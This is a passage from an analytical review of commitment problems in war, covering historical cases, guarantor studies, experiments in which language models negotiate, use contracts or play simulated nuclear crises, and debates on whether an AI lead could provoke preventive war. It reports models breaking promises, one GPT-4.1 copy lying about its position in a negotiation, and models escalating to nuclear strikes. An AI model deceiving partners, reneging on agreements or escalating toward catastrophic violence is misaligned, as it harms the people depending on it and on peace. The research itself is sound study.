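Powell uses Britain's response to Germany between 1938 and 1940 to show the limits of explaining war by private information. During the 1930s, Britain and France made increasingly large concessions because they did not know how much Hitler wanted, which fits such an explanation well. But after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident about Hitler's aims, and war became more likely. A few days before it began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning more should have made a settlement easier.

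Powell also considers the opposite reading, in which Germany was the uncertain side. Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had reason to doubt that it would fight for Poland. Powell accepts that this doubt could explain the events of 1939 and the quiet months that followed. He finds it a much less convincing explanation for the summer of 1940, when Germany planned an invasion of Britain and began an all-out air offensive, because Britain had already shown it would fight.

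These readings imply different remedies. If Britain fought because Germany would use each gain to demand more, the missing commitment was a binding limit on German demands. If Hitler misjudged Britain, a more credible British threat to defend Poland might have prevented the war. And if Hitler would never have agreed to a limit that Britain could accept, neither would have helped. Powell's evidence weakens the private-information explanation, at least for 1940, but it does not show that a binding promise would have brought peace.

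Political Violence at a Glance classifies the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a preventive war, meant to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons, but Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme at the time. Whether the war counts as one caused by a power shift therefore depends on whether coders record what leaders feared or look for an actual shift. Lebow suggests that the motives were a mixture of standing and revenge, and that anger made American leaders careless about the risks.

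Even if fear of a nuclear Iraq was decisive, it is unclear whether the obstacle to peace was the lack of a binding promise. Iraq would have lost little by giving up a programme it did not have, but it also needed to prove that it was not hiding one. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, uncertainty mattered as well as commitment, and reliable inspection might have been enough to prevent the war. If the motive was standing or revenge, neither inspection nor a promise would have removed it.

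### When outsiders enforce a settlement

The closest historical parallel to an AI commitment device is an outside power that agrees to punish whichever side breaks a settlement. Most of the evidence comes from civil wars, where the two sides usually have to disband or merge their armies unless the country splits. As Weisiger explains, drawing on Barbara Walter's work, a side that disarms while the other cheats is in great danger and can no longer enforce the terms.

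The bargaining model shows why this is difficult. Suppose rebels have a 50% chance of winning before they disarm and a 10% chance afterwards, and fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake. Their chance falls by 40 points, well above the 25-point shift that leads patient sides to war. If the rebels make the offers, a guarantor could keep the peace by imposing a penalty of at least 0.12 per period on the government for breaking the agreement. The guarantor need not be able to defeat the government, but it must stay willing to impose the penalty for as long as the rebels are weak.

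Walter's 1997 article *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* reports that only 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. Civil war negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the sides' aims, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed otherwise. This is the strongest historical evidence that r, the share of commitment-problem losses that a real device can remove, may be high. But there were few successful settlements, and outside powers could choose which agreements to guarantee.

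Page Fortna's 2003 article *Scraps of Paper?* examined a similar question for ceasefires in wars between states after 1945. She found that peace lasted longer when agreements included measures such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees by outsiders and joint commissions to settle disputes. She controlled for other conditions that make peace easier or harder to keep, because strong agreements might be more common where peace would have lasted anyway.

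Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen challenged this conclusion in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005). They argued that peace lasts when the terms match what each side could expect to gain by fighting again. Ceasefires were more likely to fail if they came about under outside pressure or if the advantage had shifted back and forth during the war. Once they took these conditions into account, they found much less support for the idea that a strong agreement makes peace last.

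Comparing guaranteed settlements with others can mislead, because outsiders choose which ones to guarantee. Suppose half of all settlements are easy to keep and survive 80% of the time, while the other half are hard to keep and survive 40% of the time. If outsiders guarantee only the easy ones, guaranteed settlements will survive twice as often as the rest, even if the guarantees do nothing. If outsiders guarantee only the hard ones and raise their survival rate to 60%, guaranteed settlements will still survive less often than the rest, even though the guarantees help. Statistical controls can correct for this only if researchers can measure what made a settlement easy or hard to keep.

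Walter's results and Werner and Yuen's can both be right. A guarantee could help two sides that want to settle but are afraid to disarm, but do much less for sides that stopped fighting only because an outsider insisted. In the second case, at least one side may still expect to gain from war, so the penalty for breaking the agreement has to outweigh that gain for as long as that side expects it.

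Some leaders benefit from war even when their country or movement does not. Weisiger describes rebel leaders who control valuable natural resources and keep most of the income for themselves. Guaranteeing disarmed soldiers' safety gives such a leader no reason to make peace. In France's war with Turkey after the First World War, a colonial faction limited press coverage in Paris and kept fighting until the legislature cut its funds. Weisiger finds that wars tend to be shorter and less deadly when the losing side is more democratic, which is some statistical evidence that public control limits such wars.

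The evidence on guarantees also comes mainly from weaker parties, while great powers fought many of the wars that matter most. Weisiger expects outsiders to have the least control over the wars they would most like to stop. He suggests that a defensive alliance could reassure a declining state, but no outside power can easily enforce an agreement between the strongest states. If AI could bind two great powers without a stronger guarantor, it would do something the historical guarantees could not, so their success rates would be a poor guide to how well it would work. To impose a penalty, however, the software would have to control something the states valued, such as weapons or money.

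### Commitments to fight

Military alliances provide the best record of what happens when states commit themselves to fighting. Brett Ashley Leeds's 2003 article *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* examines the conditions under which states started militarised disputes (threats and displays of force as well as wars) from 1816 to 1944. A state was less likely to become a target if allies had promised to defend it. A potential attacker was more likely to start a dispute if allies had promised to join an attack or outside powers had promised to stay out.

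The finding about outside powers shows that even a promise not to fight can increase conflict by removing a danger that might have restrained the attacker. Germany invaded Poland nine days after signing a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939. A commitment device that enforced only promises of peace would have enforced that pact.

Selection also affects these results. States that expect an attack have more reason to seek defenders, so defensive alliances may deter more than they appear to. States that have already decided to attack also have reason to seek partners and pledges of neutrality, so some of the disputes attributed to those pledges might have happened without them.

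Lebow's study suggests that more credible defensive commitments could have prevented some of the worst wars. He identifies nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers. In six of them, the initiator failed at least partly because of an escalation it had not expected. Before the Crimean War, for example, Russia did not take seriously the possibility that Britain and France would intervene for the Ottoman Empire. But Lebow doubts that better information would have stopped most such leaders, because those who are angry or seeking honour tend to dismiss even credible warnings.

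Defensive commitments that fail to deter can also make a war larger. In 1914 Austria, with German backing, tried to fight an isolated war against Serbia, but Russia supported Serbia, France supported Russia, and Britain supported France. Leeds measured the start of disputes, not their size, so we cannot tell from her results whether alliances reduced expected loss. If an alliance halved the chance of a war from 10% to 5% but made the war three times as destructive, expected loss would rise by half.

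Datasets of wars also leave out threats that succeed. In 238 BC Carthage gave Rome Sardinia and 1,200 talents of silver to avoid a war. This bargain could count as either a war avoided or successful extortion.

Incompatible commitments have also led to wars. Baliga and Sjöström describe how the British and French governments built forts and sent expeditions into the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. By one historian's account, they meant to claim the land and did not want a war, but local commanders clashed and neither government felt able to back down. China and India drifted into war in a similar way in 1962, after both moved forces into border areas they had never jointly defined.

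These commitments rested largely on prestige and on the difficulty of withdrawing troops. Either government could still have accepted the embarrassment and retreated. An AI system that carried out a commitment automatically could remove that option, so such commitments may be more dangerous than these were. But letters between London and the Ohio Valley took weeks to arrive, and if the governments had been able to see each other's commitments at once, they might have stopped before the two sides met.

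## Controlled experiments with people and with AI agents

Past wars rarely allow a clean comparison of settlements with and without outside guarantees, because whatever leads an outsider to guarantee a settlement may also affect whether it lasts. In an experiment, the researcher decides which participants face a power shift and which can make a binding promise. Experiments with people give good evidence that a coming power shift can cause costly conflict. Experiments with AI agents are more informative about the remedy than the cause, since in several, researchers gave language models enforceable contracts and measured what changed.

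### People facing a power shift

Game theorists usually expect people to cooperate more if they are likely to meet again. Dustin Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested whether the opposite happens when bargaining strength changes over time. Participants played for money and divided a resource over repeated rounds, and Tingley varied the chance of another round. When that chance was higher, outcomes were more wasteful, as the bargaining model predicts.

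The chance of another round works like the discount factor δ in Powell's model. In the running example, B should attack if that chance is 90% but not if it is 50%, because a smaller share in later rounds matters less when the game may end soon.

In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2014), Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas similarly found that participants fought more when the future mattered more. Winning a fight in their game brought a lasting advantage, while settling left both sides facing the same rival again. This resembles Powell's point that one war can look cheaper than military spending to deter a rival forever.

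Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) directly compared the two main explanations for war, commitment problems and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. This supports the view that better information alone would not prevent wars caused by power shifts, although the commitment problem may have already made conflict so frequent that it could not rise much further. We can't estimate s, the share of real losses that commitment problems cause, from these results because Quek chose how often power shifted and by how much.

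Jonathan Renshon, Julia Lee and Tingley added a measure of emotion in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017). While participants responded to changes in bargaining power, the researchers recorded changes in their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. Participants rejected offers when they expected their opponent to become stronger. But those who were emotionally aroused were worse at thinking ahead, and so were less prone to this kind of conflict.

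That result suggests that an AI system that always reasons several moves ahead could detect commitment problems that an agitated leader would miss, and could recommend a preventive war that the leader would not have considered. But it is uncertain how far the finding extends to real crises, because participants in a laboratory risk only a small payment, and leaders who fear for their country or their lives may react very differently.

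### AI models told that power is shifting

The closest test with AI comes from Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, three language models released in 2025. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The two models in a game moved at the same time. On every turn, each assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population centres.

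About six of the games simulated a power transition. The prompt described one side as a rising challenger and the other as a declining leader whose decline would speed up if it appeared weak. Payne found that in all of these games, the models reasoned about a closing window of opportunity and the need to act before the balance shifted. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4, playing the declining power, used the logic of preventive war and wrote that it had to act before its position deteriorated further.

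Similar reasoning led to very different behaviour. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played each other, they reached the nuclear part of the list by the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh. GPT-5.2 never went beyond a limited nuclear strike in its power-transition games and lost all of them.

A power shift probably did not cause any of this escalation. Under the published rules, forces change only through combat losses, so the rising side never actually becomes stronger. The prompts also supplied much of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 attributed the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" to its instructions, and it used the phrase while playing the rising power, which would normally have reason to wait because it expects to become stronger.

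The scoring rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and territory usually decided the winner, however much the fighting had destroyed. In Powell's terms, d, the share of the prize that war destroys, was close to zero. When d is zero, even a tiny power shift can lead patient sides to war. The models also could not propose dividing the territory. Under these rules a concession mostly meant losing territory, which makes it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, a result Payne finds remarkable.

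In response to a related criticism, that the prompts might have led the models to imitate the Cold War, Payne points out that identical prompts produced very different behaviour in different models. This is good evidence that the wording did not determine the outcome, but it does not separate the effect of the power shift from that of the rest of the briefing. Doing so would require running the same games without the rising and declining roles. The closest available comparison is a set of games about the credibility of alliances. GPT-5.2 escalated somewhat less in those games, but they also differed in other ways.

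Deadlines seem to have had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. In one of the eight, the side holding more territory after 15 turns would win an entire mineral concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and launched a nuclear strike, reasoning that it would otherwise certainly lose. This game is closer to Powell's condition than the games about rising powers, because the side that was behind expected to lose everything at once and had no later chance to recover. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so they don't fully isolate the effect of deadlines either.

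A more direct test would give language models Tingley's bargaining game, with rules that actually make one side stronger, and would also allow a comparison with people. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues found that language models of that time were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

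### Ways for people to settle

In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Erik Kimbrough and colleagues (2015) studied settlements that nobody enforces. Participants could use a procedure to resolve a dispute, but anyone who disliked the result could ignore it and start a conflict. Many kept to the result anyway.

In some versions, groups chose whether to use the procedure, and sometimes they had to pay for it. Groups that paid were much more likely to respect the result. But conflict was more common overall when the procedure cost money, presumably because some groups declined to pay and fought instead.

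People who meant to keep an agreement had more reason to pay for one, so the fee may have worked by screening out those who did not, rather than by making people keep their agreements. A similar fee would be a weak test of a state's intentions, because a state that planned to break a treaty would still pay any fee smaller than what it would gain by breaking it. That gain can be large when power is shifting.

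An earlier experiment tested a settlement that did bind the participants. In *When Parity Promotes Peace* (2014), Kimbrough, Roman Sheremeta and Timothy Shields had pairs compete for an indivisible prize, but let them agree beforehand to award it by a fair coin toss instead. In theory, evenly matched rivals should agree to the toss, and a much stronger rival should refuse because it has a better than even chance of winning a fight. The option of a toss reduced but did not eliminate conflict between evenly matched rivals. It also reduced conflict between unequal ones, so some people seem willing to give up part of their advantage for a peaceful settlement, which the bargaining model does not predict.

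Renshon, Lee and Tingley ran a second experiment that imitated features of the institutions states use to solve commitment problems, and found that these features helped. Together, these studies suggest that r, the part of the loss from commitment problems that a real device can remove, can be well above zero for people. They also suggest that the problem is less severe than theory predicts even without such a device, because people keep some promises they could profitably break.

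### Contracts and mediators for language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and scored the results on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

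Without any help, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. The researchers then added enforceable contracts, under which players pay each other depending on what they do. Each model designed a contract, all the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if the players accepted it. With contracts, the models achieved 80% of the possible gain.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in this study shows why a contract can work. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract makes any player who defects pay the other 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector brings 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting too. Each player therefore does better by cooperating,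 whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because a player would otherwise gain 1 by defecting.

Mediators were nearly as effective, raising the score to 70%. With a mediator, a player can hand its decision to a third party whose rules everyone knows in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both hand over their decisions, and defects for a player who does so alone. Nobody can then exploit a player for trusting the mediator. Such a mediator is similar to the flexible lawyers that Kalai and colleagues describe. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that contracts and mediators can each sustain cooperation between self-interested players.

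The main weakness was that some models used the devices badly. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate their decisions to the mediator even when its rules made this the best choice, and GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain with mediators. But one good proposal was often enough for the whole group, and in most of the games at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

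Contracts also changed who gained, and an increase in the total payoff can be divided very unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what full cooperation would have given it, which is possible because other players paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

The researchers also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Cooperation rose to nearly 100% with contracts or mediators and fell to about 2% without either. But users could choose only among the six original models, and an agent designed specifically to exploit contracts might do better than any of them.

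The size of these effects depends partly on the instructions given to the models. A model told to maximise its own points should defect in most of these games, so the low starting score shows that the models understood the games and followed the instructions. Real AI agents may be told to value a good reputation or avoid harm, in which case a contract would help less. GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games without a commitment device. The newer models almost always defected without one, but they generally used contracts and mediators better. If that trend continues, commitment devices will matter more for later models than for these.

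### Why repeated play is a poor guide

Tewolde and colleagues also let the same players meet repeatedly, which raised the score to 59% without any enforcement. Tingley found the opposite effect in people, because the players' strength in his game changed between rounds, and a growing side may soon be too strong to punish.

Reputation helped even less. When the models changed partners each round and could see how new partners had behaved before, they reached only 23% to 32% of the possible gain. They did slightly worse when they also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved, which in theory should help them tell justified punishment from cheating. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which people tended to give more in this kind of setting. AI agents might therefore need formal commitments in some situations where people could rely on reputation.

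None of the four games includes a power shift. The 80% score shows that language models can write and accept useful contracts when the only obstacle is the temptation to act selfishly. The games don't test whether a model would accept a contract before its rival grew stronger, or whether the contract would hold afterwards.

### A contract from proposal to enforcement

A second set of experiments comes closer to that problem, because one player has to help first and trust the other to return the help. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, built a board game called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the same corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Moving onto a square uses up one chip of that square's colour. Red has only red and green chips and Blue has only blue and green ones, so they often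 need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing.

In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves but are free to break those promises. The researchers tested six models released in 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B. The prompt described each model as a selfish agent that should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. Of the promises that came due, Haiku 4.5 broke 1%, GPT-4.1 broke 23%, and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

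One negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 shows how a contract worked. Neither player could reach the goal alone on this board. Red opened by offering to supply the chips for two of Blue's squares if Blue did the same for two of Red's, but it mistakenly offered a red chip for a blue square. Blue pointed this out and falsely claimed that it could finish without help. Red could have checked the claim against the board, but it accepted the claim and added a green chip to its next offer.

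Blue then noticed that one of the red squares on its route was still missing from the list, and proposed a corrected version. Both players agreed that Blue would pay for three blue squares on Red's route, and that Red would pay for two red squares and the green goal square on Blue's.

Another language model then turns the conversation into a structured record listing each square, who pays, who receives and the colour of the chip. The game enforces this record only once both players accept it. When Blue then moves onto one of the listed red squares, the game takes a red chip from Red's stock, and Red cannot refuse. If Red has run out of red chips, its score becomes zero.

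If both players followed the routes they had discussed, each would finish with ten chips and 70 points, the highest combined score possible. Without any help, each would have scored nothing. Enforcement protected the agreement but did not prevent Blue from making a false claim while negotiating it. The claim gained Blue 5 points, because without the extra green chip Red would have scored 75 and Blue 65.

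### Which contracts helped

Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds of contract on 80 boards. The kind in the example, which turns the agreement into computer code, raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The other two kinds made little difference overall. In one, players promised each other a share of the points for finishing. In the other, the agreement stayed in ordinary language and a language model decided at each move whether it applied.

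| Device | Measure | Without device | With device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts in the study by Tewolde and colleagues | Share of possible gain from cooperation | 7% | 80% |
| Mediators in the same study | Same | 7% | 70% |
| Repeated play in the same study | Same | 7% | 59% |
| Coded contracts in the study by Wyse and colleagues | Share of maximum combined score | 77% | 89% |
| Point-sharing contracts in the same study | Same | 77% | 78% |
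| Plain-language contracts in the same study | Same | 77% | 75% |

*Average results for language models released in 2024 and 2025. The two measures are not directly comparable.*

There is good evidence that the coded contracts worked by solving a commitment problem. In another version of the game, players exchanged chips immediately, so neither had to trust the other's promise, and coded contracts raised the combined score only from 81% to 84%. The gain was four times as large when players had to rely on promises.

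Coded contracts also helped a fairly reliable agent deal with an unreliable one. On boards where both players needed help, the researchers paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B. When Qwen-3-30B moved first, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises, and GPT-4.1 scored about 3 points on average. With a coded contract, GPT-4.1's average rose to 48.5, and Qwen-3-30B's rose from 51.5 to 65.2. As in Powell's model, the party tempted to cheat gained from losing the ability to do so.

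On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 46% of the time with a plain-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded one. The plain-language contracts usually covered slightly less help than the players needed, and the players made fewer additional deals once they had one. Enforcement was not the problem, because the model that interpreted the contracts made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves. A state that relied on an incomplete treaty could likewise fail to make the further agreements it needed.

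Some boards include something like a power shift. For example, one player may be able to pay for every square next to the goal. Both players need help early in the game, but once this player has received enough to finish, it no longer needs its partner and can refuse to pay for the partner's last moves. Without a contract, players in this position broke 30% of their promises at those squares. The rate fell to 21% when players shared points, which gave them a reason to help the other player finish. This modest improvement, in what may be the most relevant test of r in these experiments, suggests that sharing the gains from peace may be less reliable than directly controlling what the stronger side can do.

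Apart from the tests with GPT-4.1, the researchers ran each combination of model, board and contract only once. Several models gained little from coded contracts. Haiku 4.5 kept its promises without one and was already close to the maximum. Llama 4 Scout broke about half its promises and still did no better with a contract.

### Agents that learn when to commit

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, instead of using language models, which have already been trained on a great deal of written advice about bargaining. At each step, every agent proposes an action, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, the game's program enforces the plan; otherwise, each can act as it likes.

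In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents can propose to cooperate and then commit. If one agent refuses to commit, the other is also released and can defect, so the first gains nothing by refusing. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game and leaves both agents better off than mutual defection. These agents only need to see each other's proposals and decisions, unlike the programs that read each other's code.

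During training, each agent accounts for how its proposal affects the others' willingness to commit, using either direct access to their decision rules or estimates based on their behaviour. In both simple and longer games, these agents earned more than agents that learned independently or were trained with a mediator or with contracts that transfer rewards. Selfish agents can therefore learn to make useful commitments without instructions to cooperate, at least when a reliable commitment device is available.

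However, the basic version of this game would not stop a preventive war, because each commitment covers only the current step. A rising side could refuse to renew its commitment once it was strong.

### Commitment devices and threats

No published experiment seems to let AI agents bind themselves to carry out a threat. Most of the commitment devices in these studies require consent. A contract takes effect only if the players accept it, and the agents that Zhu and colleagues trained are bound only when all of them agree. Mediators can punish players who refuse to take part, which is slightly closer to a threat, but the punishment is only a return to mutual defection. The experiments therefore provide evidence about r but almost none about n, the loss from new conflict that commitment ability would create.

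The models use bargaining pressure when they have it. On some boards in CT-Bench, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, while promising nothing in return. Across the point-sharing contracts on these boards, Red gained a net 7.4 points on average when it presented an offer as final. But nothing bound Red to walk away if Blue refused, and withholding help is different from threatening harm.

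Wyse and colleagues also found that better information favoured the stronger side. When GPT-4.1 could see its partner's position, chips and best route, the stronger player negotiated a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when this information was hidden. Better verification could therefore make agreements less equal, as the theory of threats predicts.

Payne's games include many explicit threats, but the models were free not to carry them out. He counted 285 statements that a side would respond in a certain way if its opponent took a certain action. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 carried out its threats more consistently than GPT-5.2, but its opponents de-escalated only slightly more often, 29% of the time compared with 27%. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when they had not been threatened.

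Payne also concludes that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict, because two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 trusted each other's signals and escalated quickly. The evidence is thin. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were equally credible and played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash had low credibility and reached the nuclear part of the list on the first turn. With only one game for each pair, differences between the models explain the results at least as well as credibility does.

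Experiments with people, including Chlass and Miettinen's bargaining experiment, provide a little more evidence. A 2025 survey experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which Payne cites, found that people may consider nuclear threats more credible when they are backed by an automated system, because humans have less control over whether to carry them out. If so, states could have a reason to automate their threats even if automation made accidental war more likely.

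A direct test with AI agents would be easy to build. Each player could register a rule to destroy both sides' chips unless it received a certain number of points, and the experimenter could vary the chance that the rule took effect. The test would show whether more reliable commitments lead to more conflict, as some formal models predict, and whether agents learn to use conditional demands to avoid conflict.

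### Who enforces the agreement

In the contract experiments, the researchers' software controls the chips, points or moves, and no player can become strong enough to defy it. Between states, someone must still be able to penalise the rising side after it has grown, and the experiments don't test whether anyone could.

Enforcement in these studies is also close to perfect, but the formal models suggest that partly reliable commitments may be the most dangerous. None of the contract experiments tests this by varying the reliability of the commitment device.

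AI agents can sometimes enforce agreements themselves. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, János Kramár and colleagues (2022) studied programs that could agree on joint plans. These programs did better than those that could not make agreements, but they were vulnerable to programs that broke their agreements. Cheating became much less profitable when the programs punished those that had cheated. This is closer to the situation of states than a contract enforced by the game itself. But, as with Fearon's gunslingers, the victims of a broken promise can punish the cheater only if they are still strong enough.

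## Scenario studies: would a rival's AI lead provoke an attack?

A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any promise it had made, because no one would be strong enough to punish it. If powerful AI can give one state such an advantage, it could cause the largest and fastest power shift in history, and bargaining theory suggests that rivals would have reason to attack first. No state has ever held such a lead, so researchers rely on arguments and judgements rather than measurements, and they disagree about nearly every step.

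### What the argument requires

In the running example, suppose powerful AI would raise A's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to almost 1. That rise of almost 70 points is far more than the 25 points that make a patient B attack. Once A had the AI, nobody could impose the penalty needed to hold A to a promise of restraint.

Both of Fearon's mechanisms apply to this rivalry. Satellites can show how many data centres a state has, but not which algorithms they run or how capable its unreleased AI is, so each side has private information about its strength. The commitment problem is more serious. B fears A's AI mainly because A cannot guarantee that it won't use it to dominate B. If A could credibly promise to share the economic gains and leave B alone, B would do much better than in a nuclear war.

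A state's AI lead would provoke an attack only if a decisive strategic advantage looked possible, rivals saw it coming, and they believed an attack could stop it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if capabilities leapt ahead very quickly and undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up with their own projects, or interfere once they saw where the leader was heading. But a sudden leap would also give rivals less warning and less time to act, so the conditions for an attack partly conflict. The danger is greatest if a leap is fast enough to be decisive but rivals can still see it coming.

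The case for a sudden leap depends on AI speeding up AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that this may already have begun, since AI coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering. They quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, without an agreement to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely". They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though many people now expect this within a decade. More than half of those surveyed thought technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the balance of power would not necessarily change as fast as technology, because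 states would still have to manufacture new weapons and learn to use them.

### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Fearon, whose theory underlies the argument for preventive war, doubts that AI could cause such a shift between nuclear powers. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state could escape nuclear deterrence only by destroying a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or building an almost perfect defence against them.

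A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The other side could also make the task harder with decoys, random movements and control systems disconnected from outside networks.

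A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A state could smuggle small devices into its rival's cities or hide them on the seabed near the rival's ports. Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fearon also doubts that AI-driven economic growth would give a state much power over a nuclear rival. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger one.

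This dispute matters because the prospect of losing its deterrent could lead B to start a war that deterrence would otherwise have prevented. In Powell's model, no shift in power leads to war if war always destroys half or more of the benefits. A full nuclear war would probably destroy more than half, so B has no reason to attack if deterrence lasts. But suppose, extending the running example, that AI would let A defeat B later while suffering little damage, leaving B with only 0.2 per period. If B attacks now, it still wins with probability 0.7, and a patient B prefers this to waiting as long as the war destroys less than about 71% of the benefits.

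Others share Fearon's doubts for different reasons. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites Coates, who concludes that technical conditions make a decisive strategic advantage unlikely even if only one state has powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

On the other side, Rendall and colleagues suggest that people trying to work out whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon anticipates this kind of argument in his chapter. He says that if analysts may assume any ability the laws of physics allow, no defence is ever adequate, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere. Racing to get such an AI first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with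 it.

Fearon argues persuasively that a disarming strike would be very hard to plan with confidence, but he is less convincing about how quickly states could respond to new threats. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the other side did nothing, and that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation. If AI capabilities improved within months and new submarines took years to build, a state could be vulnerable for a while even if it eventually restored its deterrent. His argument also applies only to states that have nuclear weapons.

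Leaders may also act on a mistaken belief. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon thinks a deliberate nuclear first strike is unlikely. He worries more that mutual fear during an intense crisis could lead to war, which would be pre-emptive rather than preventive.

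### Would rivals see the lead coming?

Katzke and Futerman identify three situations in which a state could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war, but they find none of them reassuring. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing, so there would be less need to race against them. The state might keep its progress secret, but this would be hard because rivals could watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but a race that both sides expect to win would be so close that neither could spare time for safety.

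If rivals can steal the leader's results through espionage, they can keep pace and the leader gains little, but if they can't, they have more reason to use force. This is a strong argument against expecting a comfortable lead, though it also implies that weak security could reduce the danger of preventive war.

Rendall and colleagues think disbelief in superintelligence may keep the peace for some time, because policymakers have no experience of it and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the AI policy think tank IAPS expects China to follow American projects closely and learn much of what happens inside them. But it also says that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that the current approach, building ever larger language models, will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore know what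 an American company was doing and still not feel threatened.

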